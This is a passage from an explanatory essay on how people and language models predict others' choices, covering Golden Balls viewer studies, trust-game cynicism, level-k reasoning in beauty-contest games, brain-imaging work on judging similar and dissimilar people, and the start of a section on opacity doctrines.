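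It is less clear whether the contestants could predict each other's choices. *Split or Steal?* (Van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler, 2012) found little sign that contestants cooperated more when they had reason to expect cooperation. They may have been unable to tell what the other would do, or they may have had a fair idea and not acted on it. Asking viewers for estimates has the advantage of measuring prediction directly, since choices alone can't separate these possibilities.

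### People against an algorithm

*Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2023) compared viewers of *Golden Balls* with a fairly simple machine-learning program. Each viewer watched 20 of the final conversations and estimated the chance that a contestant would steal. The program learned from 302 contestants and then predicted what 128 others would do. It used the contestants' ages, the size of the prize, what they said and how they said it, and measurements of their faces.

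| | Viewers | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 54.1% | 65.6% |
| Chance of rating a stealer as riskier than a splitter | 54% | 71% |

The second row shows how often the viewers or the program would rate a randomly chosen contestant who split as more likely to split than a randomly chosen one who stole. Random guessing would give 50%. The viewers' 54.1% in the first row is no better than they would have done by always guessing "split", since 54% of contestants split.

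Viewers also had trouble using the program's help. In a second experiment, some viewers saw flags on four of the 20 videos, marking contestants the program rated "very likely" or "very unlikely" to steal. Three-quarters of the flags were right. Viewers who saw the flag before the video put the chance of stealing at 65% on average for contestants flagged "very likely" and 27% for those flagged "very unlikely". Viewers who saw it afterwards gave 53% and 36%, and their accuracy did not reliably improve. They gave too much weight to the impression they had already formed of the contestant.

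The program shows that the recordings contained useful information that people missed, but not how much people could learn if they were able to question the contestant face to face, as Frank and colleagues' participants were.

### What simulation can contribute

If a viewer predicts whether a contestant will cooperate by asking what she herself would do with the same prize at stake, she gets the same answer for every contestant. This simple kind of simulation can help her estimate how often contestants cooperate, as long as she is fairly typical, but it can't help her predict which ones will. She has to adjust the simulation to fit each person to do that.

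The Dutch results fit this well. Viewers who shared when they played the game themselves had expected about 11 points more sharing on the show as a whole than viewers who grabbed, and about 5 points more from the particular players they watched. Those who shared were no better or worse than those who grabbed at predicting individual players. Viewers' own choices seem to have moved all their estimates up or down together.

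A viewer could use simulation more subtly by imagining how it would feel to volunteer a promise on television and then break it. That might explain why viewers trusted unprompted promises more than prompted ones. If so, they greatly underestimated the discomfort, just as the students underestimated how reluctant they would be to give up a mug. But viewers could equally have relied on a rule of thumb that people mean what they volunteer. The program made better use of the same clues without imagining any discomfort.

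The viewers also tended to expect both players in a pair to make the same choice, but the players' actual choices were unrelated. Both players shared in 19% of episodes, about what one would expect if each had decided independently.

### Distrust that never gets corrected

Detlef Fetchenhauer and David Dunning have found that people greatly underestimate how many strangers would return money in a trust game. Their explanation is that people find out whether they judged a stranger correctly if they trust him, but usually not if they refuse.

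A lender who earns $10 on each loan that is repaid and loses $30 on each that isn't will profit only if more than 75% of borrowers repay. Suppose 80% do. A lender who thinks 90% will repay makes loans, loses money more often than she expected and lowers her estimate. A lender who thinks only 60% will repay makes no loans, so she never learns that she is wrong. Even if people started out too optimistic as often as too pessimistic, experience would correct mainly the optimists, and the average belief would end up too low.

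The same thing happens to a lender with some insight. The judge in the table turns away 38 people and has no way to learn that 24 of them would have repaid her. She sees only the 62 she trusted, and 90% of them repay, so she may think she is an excellent judge of character.

This explanation is persuasive, but people are not cynical about strangers in every setting. The Dutch viewers got the average exactly right, and Sparks and colleagues found that players predicted too much cooperation. In *Social surplus determines cooperation rates in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini, 2016), people played one of four games that differed only in what the players earned if both cooperated. Cooperation rose from 23% to 60% as those earnings rose, and the players' expectations closely followed the actual rates.

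One possible reason is that a player who defects in a prisoner's dilemma can still tell from her earnings whether the other player cooperated, whereas a sender who keeps her money in a trust game never learns how much she would have got back. This can't be the whole explanation, since Charness and colleagues' participants played only once and must have brought their expectations from daily life, where people who refuse to trust someone usually don't find out what that person would have done.

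Better feedback could make people less cynical without making them better judges of individuals. Immediately after each estimate, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy told 159 of their viewers what the contestant had chosen. These viewers were right 51.8% of the time, no better than viewers who weren't told. Twenty outcomes are enough to get a rough idea of how often contestants steal, but probably too few to learn how age, wording and prize size together predict which contestants will steal.

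## Number-guessing games and opponents who reason further ahead

Players in a beauty-contest game have a harder job than the viewers of *Golden Balls*, who were predicting people who weren't trying to predict them. The winning number depends on everyone's guess, and everyone is trying to work it out. The name comes from John Maynard Keynes, who in 1936 compared professional investment to a newspaper competition in which readers pick the prettiest faces from a hundred photographs and the prize goes to whoever comes closest to the average choice. *A Bayesian hierarchical model for inferring player strategy types* (2014) quotes the passage, in which Keynes says that investors try to anticipate "what average opinion expects the average opinion to be", and that some go further still.

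### From 50 down to 0

In one number-guessing game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, aiming for two-thirds of the average guess. Players who don't think about the others at all might pick anything, so economists usually assume that they average 50. A player who expects this should guess 33. If she expects the others to guess 33, she should guess 22, and if she expects them to guess 22, she should guess 15. Further steps approach 0, the game's Nash equilibrium, where no player can do better by changing only their own number.

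A second argument reaches 0 without assuming that anyone starts at 50. Two-thirds of the average can never be more than 67, so nobody has a reason to guess higher. If everyone sees this, the average can't exceed 67, so nobody should guess above 44. Repeating the reasoning lowers the limit to 30 and eventually to 0. The argument is sound for perfectly rational players who know that the others are rational too, but 0 is a bad guess against real people.

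In 1995, Rosemarie Nagel published results from number-guessing games played by groups of 15 to 18 students. When the target was two-thirds of the average, her students guessed 36.73 on average, according to *Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025). Nobody chose 0, and only 6% chose a number below 10, even counting sessions where the target was half the average. Two-thirds of 36.73 is about 24.5, so a player who reasoned two steps ahead and guessed 22 would have done very well, while a game theorist who guessed 0 would have lost. When the students played again after seeing the results, their guesses moved towards 0.

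### Two models of limited reasoning

Economists describe such behavior as level-k reasoning. A level-0 player has no beliefs about the others. A level-k player assumes that everyone else reasons exactly one step less than she does, and she chooses the best response to that. Oddly, a level-3 player works out what players at levels 0 and 1 would do but assumes that no one else in the game is at those levels.

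Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong removed this oddity in 2004 with their cognitive hierarchy model, in which a player believes that the others are spread over all the levels below hers. The model assumes that the number of steps people take follows a Poisson distribution, which depends only on its average. Camerer and colleagues found that an average of about 1.5 steps fitted the results of many games. With that average, the two models make these predictions for the two-thirds game:

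| Level | Share of players | Guess, level-k | Guess, cognitive hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 33% | 33 | 33 |
| 2 | 25% | 22 | 27 |
| 3 | 13% | 15 | 24 |
| 4 | 5% | 10 | 23 |

For example, a level-2 player in the cognitive hierarchy model thinks that 40% of the others are at level 0 and 60% at level 1. She expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40, so she guesses 27. *Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning* (2026) treats the models as two ends of one scale. At one end, a player assumes everyone else is one level below her, and at the other, she weights every lower level by how common it is.

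The level-k and cognitive hierarchy models differ most in their predictions for people who reason many steps ahead. A level-10 player guesses 1 in the level-k model. In the cognitive hierarchy model she guesses about 22, even if she could reason further, because she knows that most people stop early. The average guess in that model is about 33, and two-thirds of that is 22, so her guess is also the winning number. Winning against ordinary people therefore takes some knowledge of where they stop, as well as the ability to reason further than they do.

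### How many steps people take

A single guess is weak evidence of how someone reasoned. A player might guess 33 because she expects an average of 50, or because 33 is her lucky number. Miguel Costa-Gomes and Vincent Crawford addressed this in 2006 by having each person play 16 two-player guessing games with different limits and targets, so that each level implied its own series of 16 guesses. Of their 88 participants, 43 matched one type's guesses exactly in at least seven games, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. Twenty of them fitted level 1, twelve level 2, three level 3, and eight the equilibrium. The other 45 were harder to classify.

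Another approach is to read what players write to each other. *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests* (2026) describes an earlier beauty contest in which teammates exchanged messages about what to guess. The messages suggested that about a fifth of the players weren't reasoning about the others, a share close to the cognitive hierarchy model's 22%.

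Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein designed a game in 2012 that makes the steps of reasoning easier to see. Two players each ask for an amount from 11 to 20 and receive it. A player who asks for exactly one less than the other also gets a bonus of 20. Someone who ignores the other player will ask for 20, so one step of reasoning leads to 19, two steps to 18, and so on.

| Amount | Steps | Share of players | Share in equilibrium |
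|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 6% | 5% |
| 19 | 1 | 12% | 10% |
| 18 | 2 | 30% | 15% |
| 17 | 3 | 32% | 20% |
| 16 | 4 | 6% | 25% |
| 15 | 5 | 1% | 25% |
| 11 to 14 | 6 or more | 13% | 0% |

Most players reasoned two or three steps ahead in this game, compared with one or two in the games of Nagel and of Costa-Gomes and Crawford, perhaps partly because subtracting one is easier than multiplying by two-thirds. A person doesn't seem to reason the same number of steps ahead in every game.

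### Why a deeper thinker looks like a shallower one

A level-2 player in the 11–20 game expects her opponent to ask for 19, so she asks for 18. If he is at level 3, he asks for 17 and collects the bonus. She has mistaken him for a level-1 player, and she would make the same mistake about someone at level 7. In the cognitive hierarchy model, she expects a mix of lower levels but still gives no weight to anyone at her own level or above. In both models, every player who reasons at all believes she has reasoned further than everyone else, which can be true of at most one player in a group.

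In these models, this form of simulation works only for opponents who reason fewer steps ahead than the player does. To arrive at 18, she first had to go through the reasoning that leads to 19, and she uses that earlier stage of her own reasoning as her model of him. She has no such stage for a level-3 player. If she worked out that such a player would ask for 17, her best response would be 16, and she would then be at level 4, reasoning further ahead than he does.

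Watching the opponent doesn't always correct the mistake. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) gives the example of two people dividing a pool of items, where each gets what they ask for only if the requests are compatible. If an unreasoning player asks for certain items, the best response is to ask for all the rest, and the best response to that is to ask for the original items. A player who has thought two steps ahead therefore makes the same request as one who hasn't thought at all.

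The ceiling comes partly from how the two models are defined, though. Real people can think "he is better at this than I am", but neither model allows for that belief.

### Measured depth depends on beliefs about the opponent

A guess of 33 could mean that a player can't reason any further, or that she can but doesn't expect the others to. Marina Agranov and colleagues tested this in 2012 by varying the opponents. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, report that participants in that study chose lower numbers against graduate students than against undergraduates. So at least some of the people who guessed high against undergraduates could have reasoned further.

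Larbi Alaoui and Antonio Penta separated ability from belief more explicitly in 2016. In their theory, a player keeps reasoning as long as another step seems worth the effort, which limits how far she gets. She then acts on her belief about how far her opponent gets. They sorted students into more and less sophisticated groups, by field of study or by a test, and had them play a version of the 11–20 game. The students tended to take more steps against the more sophisticated group, and also when the bonus was larger.

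According to this theory, a player's beliefs about the opponent matter only up to the player's own limit. Someone who can follow three steps will take one step against a person she thinks takes none, but three against anyone she thinks takes two or more, even if she is sure he takes ten. Other experiments suggest that some people hardly adjust at all. Alekseenko and colleagues cite a study in which players with high scores on cognitive tests responded to their opponents' ability, and another in which players below a certain level of ability did not adapt.

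People don't necessarily find a stronger opponent harder to predict. Alekseenko and colleagues describe a 2008 experiment in which 72% of participants thought they could predict a game theorist better than a granny, and the same share would rather have played the theorist. This makes sense if they expected the theorist to follow the textbook. But a good theorist also thinks about who else is playing. In an 18-player two-thirds game at game theory conferences, the average guess was 19, well below the economics students' average of 29 but far above the textbook answer of 0.

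### People who play against language models

Barak and Costa-Gomes extended this question to language models. In April 2024 they had 72 students play the two-thirds game in groups of three for a prize of £3, first against two other students and later against ChatGPT and Claude. The students' average guess was 29 against people and 23 against the models. Half of them guessed lower against the models, by an average of 18 points, while just over a third guessed higher, by an average of 7. The share who chose 0 rose from 4% against people to 15% against the models.

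Eleven students chose 0 against the models, and six of them said the models could reason their way to that choice. Four expected the models to cooperate by all choosing the same number and sharing the prize. The second reason is surprising, because the prize doesn't grow when players share it. It also shows that a low guess can come from a belief about the opponents' motives, even though a level-k analysis would count it as many steps of reasoning.

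Part of the difference may come from practice, because every student played against people first and so had more time to think before facing the models. When the one session that began with the relevant game against people is excluded, the gap shrinks from 6 points to 4, which could be due to chance. The rise in zeros was more robust, but it is also uncertain because there were so few students.

The two models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, had both chosen 50. The students who expected 0 had greatly overestimated them, but the mistake did not hurt their chances of winning, because any guess below 50 wins against two players who choose 50. If the third player chooses 0, for example, the average is about 33 and the target is about 22, which is closer to 0 than to 50.

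### Language models that play against people

Alekseenko and colleagues asked five models available in 2024 and 2025 to play in 16 versions of the game that earlier researchers had run with people. Each model guessed 50 times per version. They conclude that the models see their competitors as more sophisticated than human players do, because the models mostly guessed lower than the people had. But people guess too high to win, so a lower guess may just be a better one. The following table compares the models' average guesses with the number that would have won, which is roughly the target fraction of the people's average:

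| Game | People | Winning number | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the average, Nagel's students | 27.1 | 13.5 | 12.7 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| Two-thirds, Nagel's students | 36.7 | 24.5 | 16.2 | 22.0 | 22.2 | 14.9 | 2.8 |
| Two-thirds, economics students | 29.3 | 19.5 | 20.6 | 26.1 | 23.7 | 23.3 | 15.9 |
| Two-thirds, game theory conferences | 19.0 | 12.7 | 15.3 | 20.5 | 21.6 | 7.4 | 0.7 |

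In 18 of these 20 cases, the model's average guess was below the people's average, but it was below the winning number in only 11. In 16 cases, it was closer to the winning number than the people's average was. Only Llama consistently guessed as if people reasoned further ahead than they did, and it missed by a wide margin against Nagel's students and at the conferences. Against Nagel's students in the two-thirds game, all five models guessed too low, but the two GPT models missed by less than 3.

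The instructions also make the low guesses harder to interpret. They told each model that it had the same skills, knowledge and intelligence as its opponents, which amounts to telling it to assume they would reason as it does. A model that can reason all the way to 0 and accepts that the others are its equals has a good reason to guess 0. The models did adjust their guesses to the descriptions of their opponents. Gemini, for instance, guessed 0.4 on average against people with high scores on a test of careful thinking, and 24.9 against people with low scores.

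Models from 2026 show clearer signs of reasoning too far. In *BehaviorBench*, Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) had 20 models play against the recorded guesses of people on an online platform for economics games. The models could see the averages of earlier rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 won most often, each in 17% of sessions, and Claude Opus 5 won 16%. GPT-5.4 won only 8% and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol 10%. These win rates are hard to judge without knowing the group size, since an average player in a group of ten would win 10% of the time. But GPT-4.1, an older model that doesn't reason at length before it answers, beat three newer GPT models that do.

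The models' first guesses suggest why. Huang and colleagues measured how far, on average, a model's guesses would have to move to match the distribution of people's guesses. For GPT-5.4 and the two GPT-5.6 models, the distance was about 35 points. People's guesses often average 35, which would put a model that always guessed 0 about 35 points away, so these models were probably guessing 0 or close to it. The five general-purpose models with the largest distances won between 8% and 11% of their sessions, while eight of the other nine won between 12% and 17%.

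This doesn't necessarily mean the GPT models were wrong about people. The prompt for the first guess mentioned "other players" without saying who they were, and 0 is an excellent guess against copies of oneself. When Huang and colleagues instead asked GPT-5.6 Sol to describe how a population of people would choose in nine game situations, its average error was 6.5 points, compared with 24.9 when they built the distribution from its own choices. The students who chose 0 against chatbots in 2024 were wrong about the models of the time, but they would probably have been close to right about these GPT models.

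Language models don't outreason people in every game. In *Colonel Blotto*, players divide a fixed stock of resources among several battlefields, and whoever commits more to a battlefield wins it. *Not Yet* (2026) describes tournaments in which the battlefields were states. When equal numbers of human and model strategies competed, the human strategies won 4.63 states per duel and the model strategies won 4.37. The researchers put 27% of the models' strategies in the lowest category of reasoning, compared with 7% of the people's.

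Some games also reward strong play without any insight into the opponent. When one player's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy at least breaks even on average against anyone. *GENSTRAT* (2026) tested ten models in two-player betting games against such a strategy. For 99.1% of GPT-6 Astra's decisions, no other choice would have been better, yet the study found that reasoning about the opponent did not yet help. In a beauty contest, however, the equilibrium guess loses when the other players are ordinary students.

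### Knowing that an opponent is stronger

If someone tells a player exactly how many steps her opponent takes, the ceiling in the level-k model disappears. Zhang and Sarkar tested four language models from 2026 in games designed so that each number of steps leads to a different choice. They told the models that the opponent was at a level from 0 to 9. Three of the models gave exactly the right response in 71% to 93% of trials, depending on the game. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in only 41% to 54%, but it was nearly always within one level, and when it missed, its individual steps were correct but it took one too few.

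The models had more trouble when they had to infer the opponent's level of reasoning from 30 of its past choices. Even when those choices contained little noise, accuracy varied by game, from 81–91% in a version of the 11–20 game to less than 3% in a bargaining game. When the opponent didn't reason at all, the models often identified its likely choice correctly but then reasoned several steps too far.

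In all these games, a deeper opponent repeats the same step more times than a shallower one. A predictor who knows the procedure and the number of steps can follow it to the end. That makes a level-9 player much easier to understand than an unlike mind, whose choices come from a procedure the predictor doesn't have.

A player who knows only that her opponent is stronger can still use this in a beauty contest, because more reasoning always leads to a lower number. She can guess 15 instead of 22 without knowing whether he will say 10 or 3. But in one of Zhang and Sarkar's games, five players are arranged in a ring, and the best choices at successive levels are 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16 and 13. A player who knows that a neighbor has thought further ahead still can't tell whether to expect a higher number or a lower one. In the 11–20 game, a player can avoid the problem by asking for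 20, which she gets whatever her opponent does, but she gives up any chance of the bonus.

Experience with an opponent helps only if the predictor can find the pattern in its moves. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026), people and language models played repeatedly against computer programs that followed fixed rules. Both beat the simpler programs at rates well above chance, and the best models found the patterns sooner than people did. Neither did much better than chance against the most complex program.

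The chess player has the same problem if her opponent is a grandmaster. She can predict that he will win, and she can predict some of his moves, such as an obvious recapture. But if she could predict all of them, she could play them herself and would be as strong as he is. So as long as he is the better player, she must be unable to predict his move in some positions, and those are probably where he beats her.

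## Brain scans of people judging similar and dissimilar others

A player's guess in a beauty contest shows what she expects the others to do, but not how she formed that expectation. She may have gone through their reasoning herself or applied a rule about how far students usually get. Neuroscientists have tried to find out by scanning people's brains as they predict someone else's opinions or choices. If people use their own minds as a model of other minds, predicting another person's preferences should produce some of the same brain activity as reporting their own. The overlap should also be larger when the other person seems similar to them, because the model is most useful then.

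Most of this research uses functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures the activity of neurons indirectly by detecting changes in blood oxygen. These changes follow a few seconds after neurons in an area become more active. Researchers compare the signal during two tasks, such as judging oneself and judging someone else, and look for places where it differs. They divide the brain into small blocks called voxels, each containing hundreds of thousands of neurons.

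The experiments focus on the medial prefrontal cortex, which lies behind the forehead, where the two halves of the brain face each other. Anatomists call its lower part ventral and its upper part dorsal.

### A liberal and a conservative stranger

For *Dissociable Medial Prefrontal Contributions to Judgments of Similar and Dissimilar Others* (2006), Mitchell, Macrae and Banaji scanned 15 students from universities around Boston. Each student first read about two invented strangers. One had liberal views and took part in activities common among students at liberal arts colleges in the Northeast. The other was a conservative fundamentalist Christian at a university in the Midwest. In the scanner, the students judged how likely each stranger was to agree with opinions such as "European films are generally better than the ones made in Hollywood", and gave their own answers.

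Afterwards, a sorting task measured how quickly the students could pair words like "me" and "mine" with each stranger's photograph. The eight who associated themselves most strongly with the liberal formed one group, for whom the liberal counted as similar. For the other seven, the conservative did. The signal then changed as follows, in percent:

| Region | Similar stranger | Dissimilar stranger |
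|---|---|---|
| Ventral | 0.18 | −0.11 |
| Dorsal | 0.57 | 0.82 |

The dorsal region was clearly active for both strangers, so the balance between the two regions shifted rather than activity switching from one to the other. The figures probably exaggerate the difference, because Mitchell and colleagues picked out these regions for showing it.

A second analysis compared responses by answer, regardless of who the stranger was. When students gave a stranger the same answer as themselves, ventral activity was nearly the same as when they answered for themselves, and it was lower when they gave a different answer. We would expect this if they were consulting their own opinions. However, they presumably gave their own answer more often for the similar stranger, so the two analyses overlap.

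The grouping is the weakest part of the experiment. Only three of the 15 students described themselves as at all conservative, so at least four of the seven in the second group did not. In the sorting task, the first group was 120 milliseconds faster on average when pairing themselves with the liberal, while the second group was only 13 milliseconds faster with the conservative. Most of the second group probably saw the conservative as no more foreign than the liberal, rather than as similar to themselves.

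### Repetition suppression

Even if judging oneself and judging a similar person activate the same voxel, they may use different neurons inside it. Researchers can test for this with repetition suppression, the tendency of neurons to respond less when something is repeated soon afterwards. If one task weakens the response to another, the two probably use many of the same neurons. *neuroimaging shows use of self thoughts* (Bownds, 2008) reproduces an example with numbers. If the response to "3" is weaker after "4" but not after "40", many of the neurons that represent 3 probably also help to represent 4, but not 40.

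In *Repetition suppression of ventromedial prefrontal activity during judgments of self and others* (Jenkins, Macrae and Mitchell, 2008), participants answered a question about their own preferences or opinions immediately after judging themselves, a person who shared their political attitudes, or a person with opposing ones. The ventromedial prefrontal response to the question about themselves was weaker after they had judged themselves or the similar person, but not reliably weaker after they had judged the dissimilar person.

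The order of the judgments helps to interpret this result, because participants answered for the other person first and then for themselves. If they consult their own view to answer for a similar person, they have already done some of the thinking needed to answer for themselves. The two questions were different in half of the pairs, so participants often couldn't just repeat an answer. Jenkins and colleagues also located the ventral region with a separate task, which avoids the exaggeration in the 2006 figures.

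But participants could have remembered an opinion instead of simulating a decision. The result is therefore good evidence that people refer to themselves when judging similar others, and much weaker evidence that they simulate those others.

Other experiments make the effect harder to interpret. *The posterior cerebellum supports the explicit sequence learning linked to trait attribution* found repetition suppression in the ventral region for the features of objects as well as the traits of people, perhaps because both tasks required abstract judgments. *Learning-Induced Plasticity in Medial Prefrontal Cortex Predicts Preference Malleability* used suppression to measure how similar the brain's responses to two people were, and linked changes in this measure to shifts in participants' own preferences. An overlap between self and other could therefore also arise because people's preferences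 move towards the other person's.

The coordinates reported for the ventral region also differ between the two experiments on political similarity. They are about 27 millimeters apart, on opposite sides of the midline.

### Moving away from one's own answer

If people start from their own view and adjust it step by step, predictions further from their own answer should take longer. *Anchoring and adjustment during social inferences* (2013) found this pattern in response times, but only when people judged similar others. For dissimilar others, response time didn't depend on how far the prediction was from their own answer, which fits the idea that people rely on stereotypes instead.

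Diana Tamir and Jason Mitchell had looked for the same adjustment in 2010 by scanning 64 people. They found a region of medial prefrontal cortex that was more active the further the predicted answer was from the participant's own. This seems to conflict with the 2006 experiment, in which ventral activity was lower when the two answers differed. The findings may concern different parts of the medial prefrontal cortex, but together they make it hard to treat activity there as a simple measure of how much people rely on themselves.

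### Liking, closeness and value

People tend to like those who resemble them, so the brain activity could reflect liking rather than similarity. In a second sorting task, Mitchell and colleagues' students paired positive words more easily with the similar stranger. The difference in ventral activity between the two strangers correlated about as strongly with this liking (r = 0.58) as with similarity (r = 0.54). They replied that dorsal activity was related to similarity (r = −0.72) but not reliably to liking (r = −0.28). But with only 15 people, a true correlation of −0.5 could easily come out at −0.28. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that separating liking from similarity remained a significant challenge.

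Friends are usually both similar to us and familiar, and they matter more to us than strangers do. *Clan mentality* (2010) tested similarity against closeness and concluded that the medial prefrontal cortex responds to people who are close to us. *On the Role of the Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex in Self-Processing* (D'Argembeau, 2013) goes further and suggests that the ventral part of this region represents how much something matters to a person. Activity there also follows the value people put on money and food. In one experiment, participants sorted pictures of objects into a basket marked "mine" or one marked with another person's name, and imagined owning the objects in their own basket. The ventral part responded more to their own objects than to the other person's, even though objects have no minds to simulate.

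This doesn't rule out simulation. Someone who predicts another person's choice by making it herself has to value the options, and the ventral activity might reflect that valuing. But the same activity would appear if she cared more about people like herself.

### Divisions that don't follow similarity

Nicolle, Klein-Flügge and colleagues (2012), in *An Agent Independent Axis for Executed and Modeled Choice*, found that the brain tracks another person's values and choices even when they are irrelevant to the task, using the same computations as for a person's own choices. Activity in ventral regions reflected the choice the participant was making, whether for herself or for a partner, while activity in dorsal regions reflected the choice she was only modeling, which could be her own.

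The shared computations support simulation theory. But if Nicolle and colleagues are right, the dorsal region isn't reserved for thinking about people unlike oneself. Their finding also suggests another reading of the 2006 result. Students answering for the dissimilar stranger often had a different answer of their own, and some of the extra dorsal activity could have come from that unused answer.

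Schurz, Kogler and colleagues (2015), in *Differentiating Self-Projection from Simulation during Mentalizing*, tried to separate projection from simulation using colors. They asked 24 students in Salzburg which of two colors they preferred, and which a typical student of their own sex or a typical retiree of the opposite sex would prefer. Some pairs were clearly different colors, like green and blue, and others were two shades of the same color. The researchers expected the students to simulate more when judging shades, because people may have theories about who likes blue, but hardly anyone has a theory about who likes which shade of green.

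The students' predictions fitted this quite well. For two similar shades, almost 80% of their predictions for the other student matched their own choice, compared with about 50% of those for the retiree. With two options, one would expect 50% to match if the students' own preferences did not affect their predictions.

The scans did not show the expected pattern. The ventral region was active when students predicted for someone similar, but the type of color pair did not significantly affect its activity. Its response was reliably stronger for the student than for the retiree only when the colors were clearly different, which was the condition meant to encourage theory. Areas towards the side and back of the brain that help to sort colors into categories were more active for clearly different colors, and this increase was about the same for both targets. Schurz and colleagues concluded that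 people use projection and theory at the same time. This interpretation is reasonable, but sorting colors into categories is only an indirect sign that someone is using a theory about people.

Activity in the dorsal region also depends on the kind of question. *Dissociable neural systems supporting knowledge about human character and appearance* (Moran, Lee and Gabrieli, 2011) had people judge themselves, their mothers and President Bush. The region was more active for questions about character, such as honesty, than for those about appearance.

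Combining many studies gives a more reliable but less clear-cut picture. D'Argembeau reports that a 2012 meta-analysis by Denny and colleagues found a gradient in the medial prefrontal cortex, with lower (ventral) areas more strongly associated with judgments about oneself and higher areas with judgments about others. A separate analysis of 12 experiments, *Cortical Midline Structures and Autobiographical-Self Processes*, found medial prefrontal activity for judgments of both close and distant people. Newer work, including the 2025 study *Self-referential belief shares common neural correlates with general belief*, also links the ventral region to the self. But comparing judgments about oneself with judgments about others doesn't test whether people process similar and dissimilar others differently.

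### From activity to process

Neuroscientists make a reverse inference when they conclude from activity in a brain region that a person was using a particular mental process. The inference is weaker the more often the region is active for other reasons. Suppose a region is active in 80% of cases in which people simulate, and a researcher initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a person is simulating. Seeing activity should raise her estimate to 89% if the region is active in 10% of other cases, but only to 57% if it is active in 60% of them.

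These percentages are invented, but the ventral region does respond to many things besides other minds. Jääskeläinen and Kosonogov (2023), in *Perspective taking in the human brain*, note that its activity for similar others overlaps with areas people use to recall their own past. A theory-theorist could say that someone judging a similar person draws on more memories and then reasons from them as usual.

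The medial prefrontal cortex is also often active when people are resting. Frith (2007), in *The social brain?*, suggests that people with nothing to do in a scanner may be wondering about the experimenter's real motives. That could hide the effect of a mindreading task, because researchers would be comparing one kind of mindreading with another. This overlap could be one reason Otti, Wohlschlaeger and Noll-Hussong (2015), in *Is the Medial Prefrontal Cortex Necessary for Theory of Mind?*, detected no medial prefrontal activity when 20 people watched a standard film of moving triangles.

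### Damage and stimulation

A brain region can be active during a task without being necessary for it. Studies of people with brain damage can test whether a region is necessary, but the results conflict. Frith describes several studies in which groups of patients with prefrontal damage did badly on mindreading tasks, even after accounting for more general problems with planning and control. But he also describes a patient with damage confined to the medial prefrontal cortex who performed normally on these tasks.

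D'Argembeau describes another patient, who had extensive ventral damage but could still introspect and had a largely intact self-concept. If people consult their own minds mainly through this region, the damage should have impaired the patient more. The case would be a particular problem for Goldman's account, in which the predictor has to recognize her own simulated state by introspection. One patient can't settle the question, because people sometimes find other ways to do a task after an injury.

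If there are two routes, ventral damage should impair predictions about similar people more than predictions about dissimilar ones, and dorsal damage should do the reverse. Evidence about mindreading in general can't confirm this more specific prediction. Evidence from the patients with Huntington's disease who have trouble both feeling disgust and recognizing it in others comes closer, but only for one emotion.

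Stimulation gives clearer causal evidence for a different region, the temporoparietal junction, towards the back and side of the brain. Jääskeläinen and Kosonogov report that applying a weak electric current there confirmed that the region helps people judge how a scene looks from someone else's position. Working out what another person sees differs from predicting what they will choose, and the result doesn't provide causal support for the ventral and dorsal division.

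### Autistic participants and machine opponents

In most of these experiments, the dissimilar person had different opinions or belonged to a different age group. Such people differ from the participant mainly in what they know and prefer, so the scans provide little evidence about how people predict an unlike mind.

A study of autistic and non-autistic adults comes closer to showing that people use different processes to judge similar and dissimilar others. In *Similarity hypothesis*, Komeda (2015) describes an experiment in which 15 autistic and 15 non-autistic adults in Japan read sentences about characters, some of whom had autistic traits, such as preferring to be alone. Ventral activity rose in autistic participants for the autistic characters and in non-autistic participants for the others. Komeda suggests that autistic people may seem to lack empathy partly because researchers usually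 test them with non-autistic characters. The scans are weak evidence, though, because the task asked participants whether they were similar to the character, which requires them to think about themselves even if they wouldn't do so when predicting someone.

Machines are a more extreme case than dissimilar people. *Attachment, Mentalizing and Trauma* describes an early study in which the medial prefrontal cortex was more active when participants believed they were interacting with a person rather than a computer. The partner behaved the same way in both conditions, so the difference must have come from what the participants believed.

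Two later experiments added robots. In 2008, Sören Krach and colleagues scanned 20 people playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma against what they believed were a computer, a simple robot, a humanlike robot and a person. Medial prefrontal activity rose steadily with how humanlike the opponent was. In 2012, Thierry Chaminade and colleagues scanned people playing rock-paper-scissors against what they believed were a person, a humanoid robot with artificial intelligence and a computer choosing at random. In that study, the medial prefrontal cortex responded only to the person.

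The two results conflict on whether people treat a robot as partly like a person or not like one at all. Krach's players also enjoyed the game more and felt more competitive as the opponent became more humanlike, so the rise in brain activity may partly reflect how much they cared about the game. Because the opponents' moves were random, the experiment couldn't measure whether anyone predicted well.

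Even a clear drop in activity for machines could mean either that people attribute less of a mind to the machine or that they attribute one by a different process. *The Neural Bases of Directed and Spontaneous Mental State Attributions*, a study of how people think about groups such as companies, treats the same question as open for human targets. The difference matters for predicting a machine, because a player who thinks a robot has no intentions may look for a pattern in its moves, while one who thinks it has unfamiliar intentions has to work out what they are.

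## Societies that hold other minds to be unknowable

The anthropologist Joel Robbins found that the Urapmin of Papua New Guinea reacted with something close to fear or disgust when he suggested that they might know another person's thoughts. He felt as if he had asked them to spy on someone doing something shameful.

In 2008, Robbins and Alan Rumsey edited a collection of articles about such reactions in the journal *Anthropological Quarterly*. Anthropologists use the term "opacity doctrine" for a society's stated view that people cannot know, or should not claim to know, what is in another person's mind. Rumsey notes in *Intersubjectivity, deception and the 'opacity of other minds'* that people in many parts of the world make this claim. If they really don't read minds, they must have some way other than projection of knowing whom to trust.

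### Private thoughts and public speech

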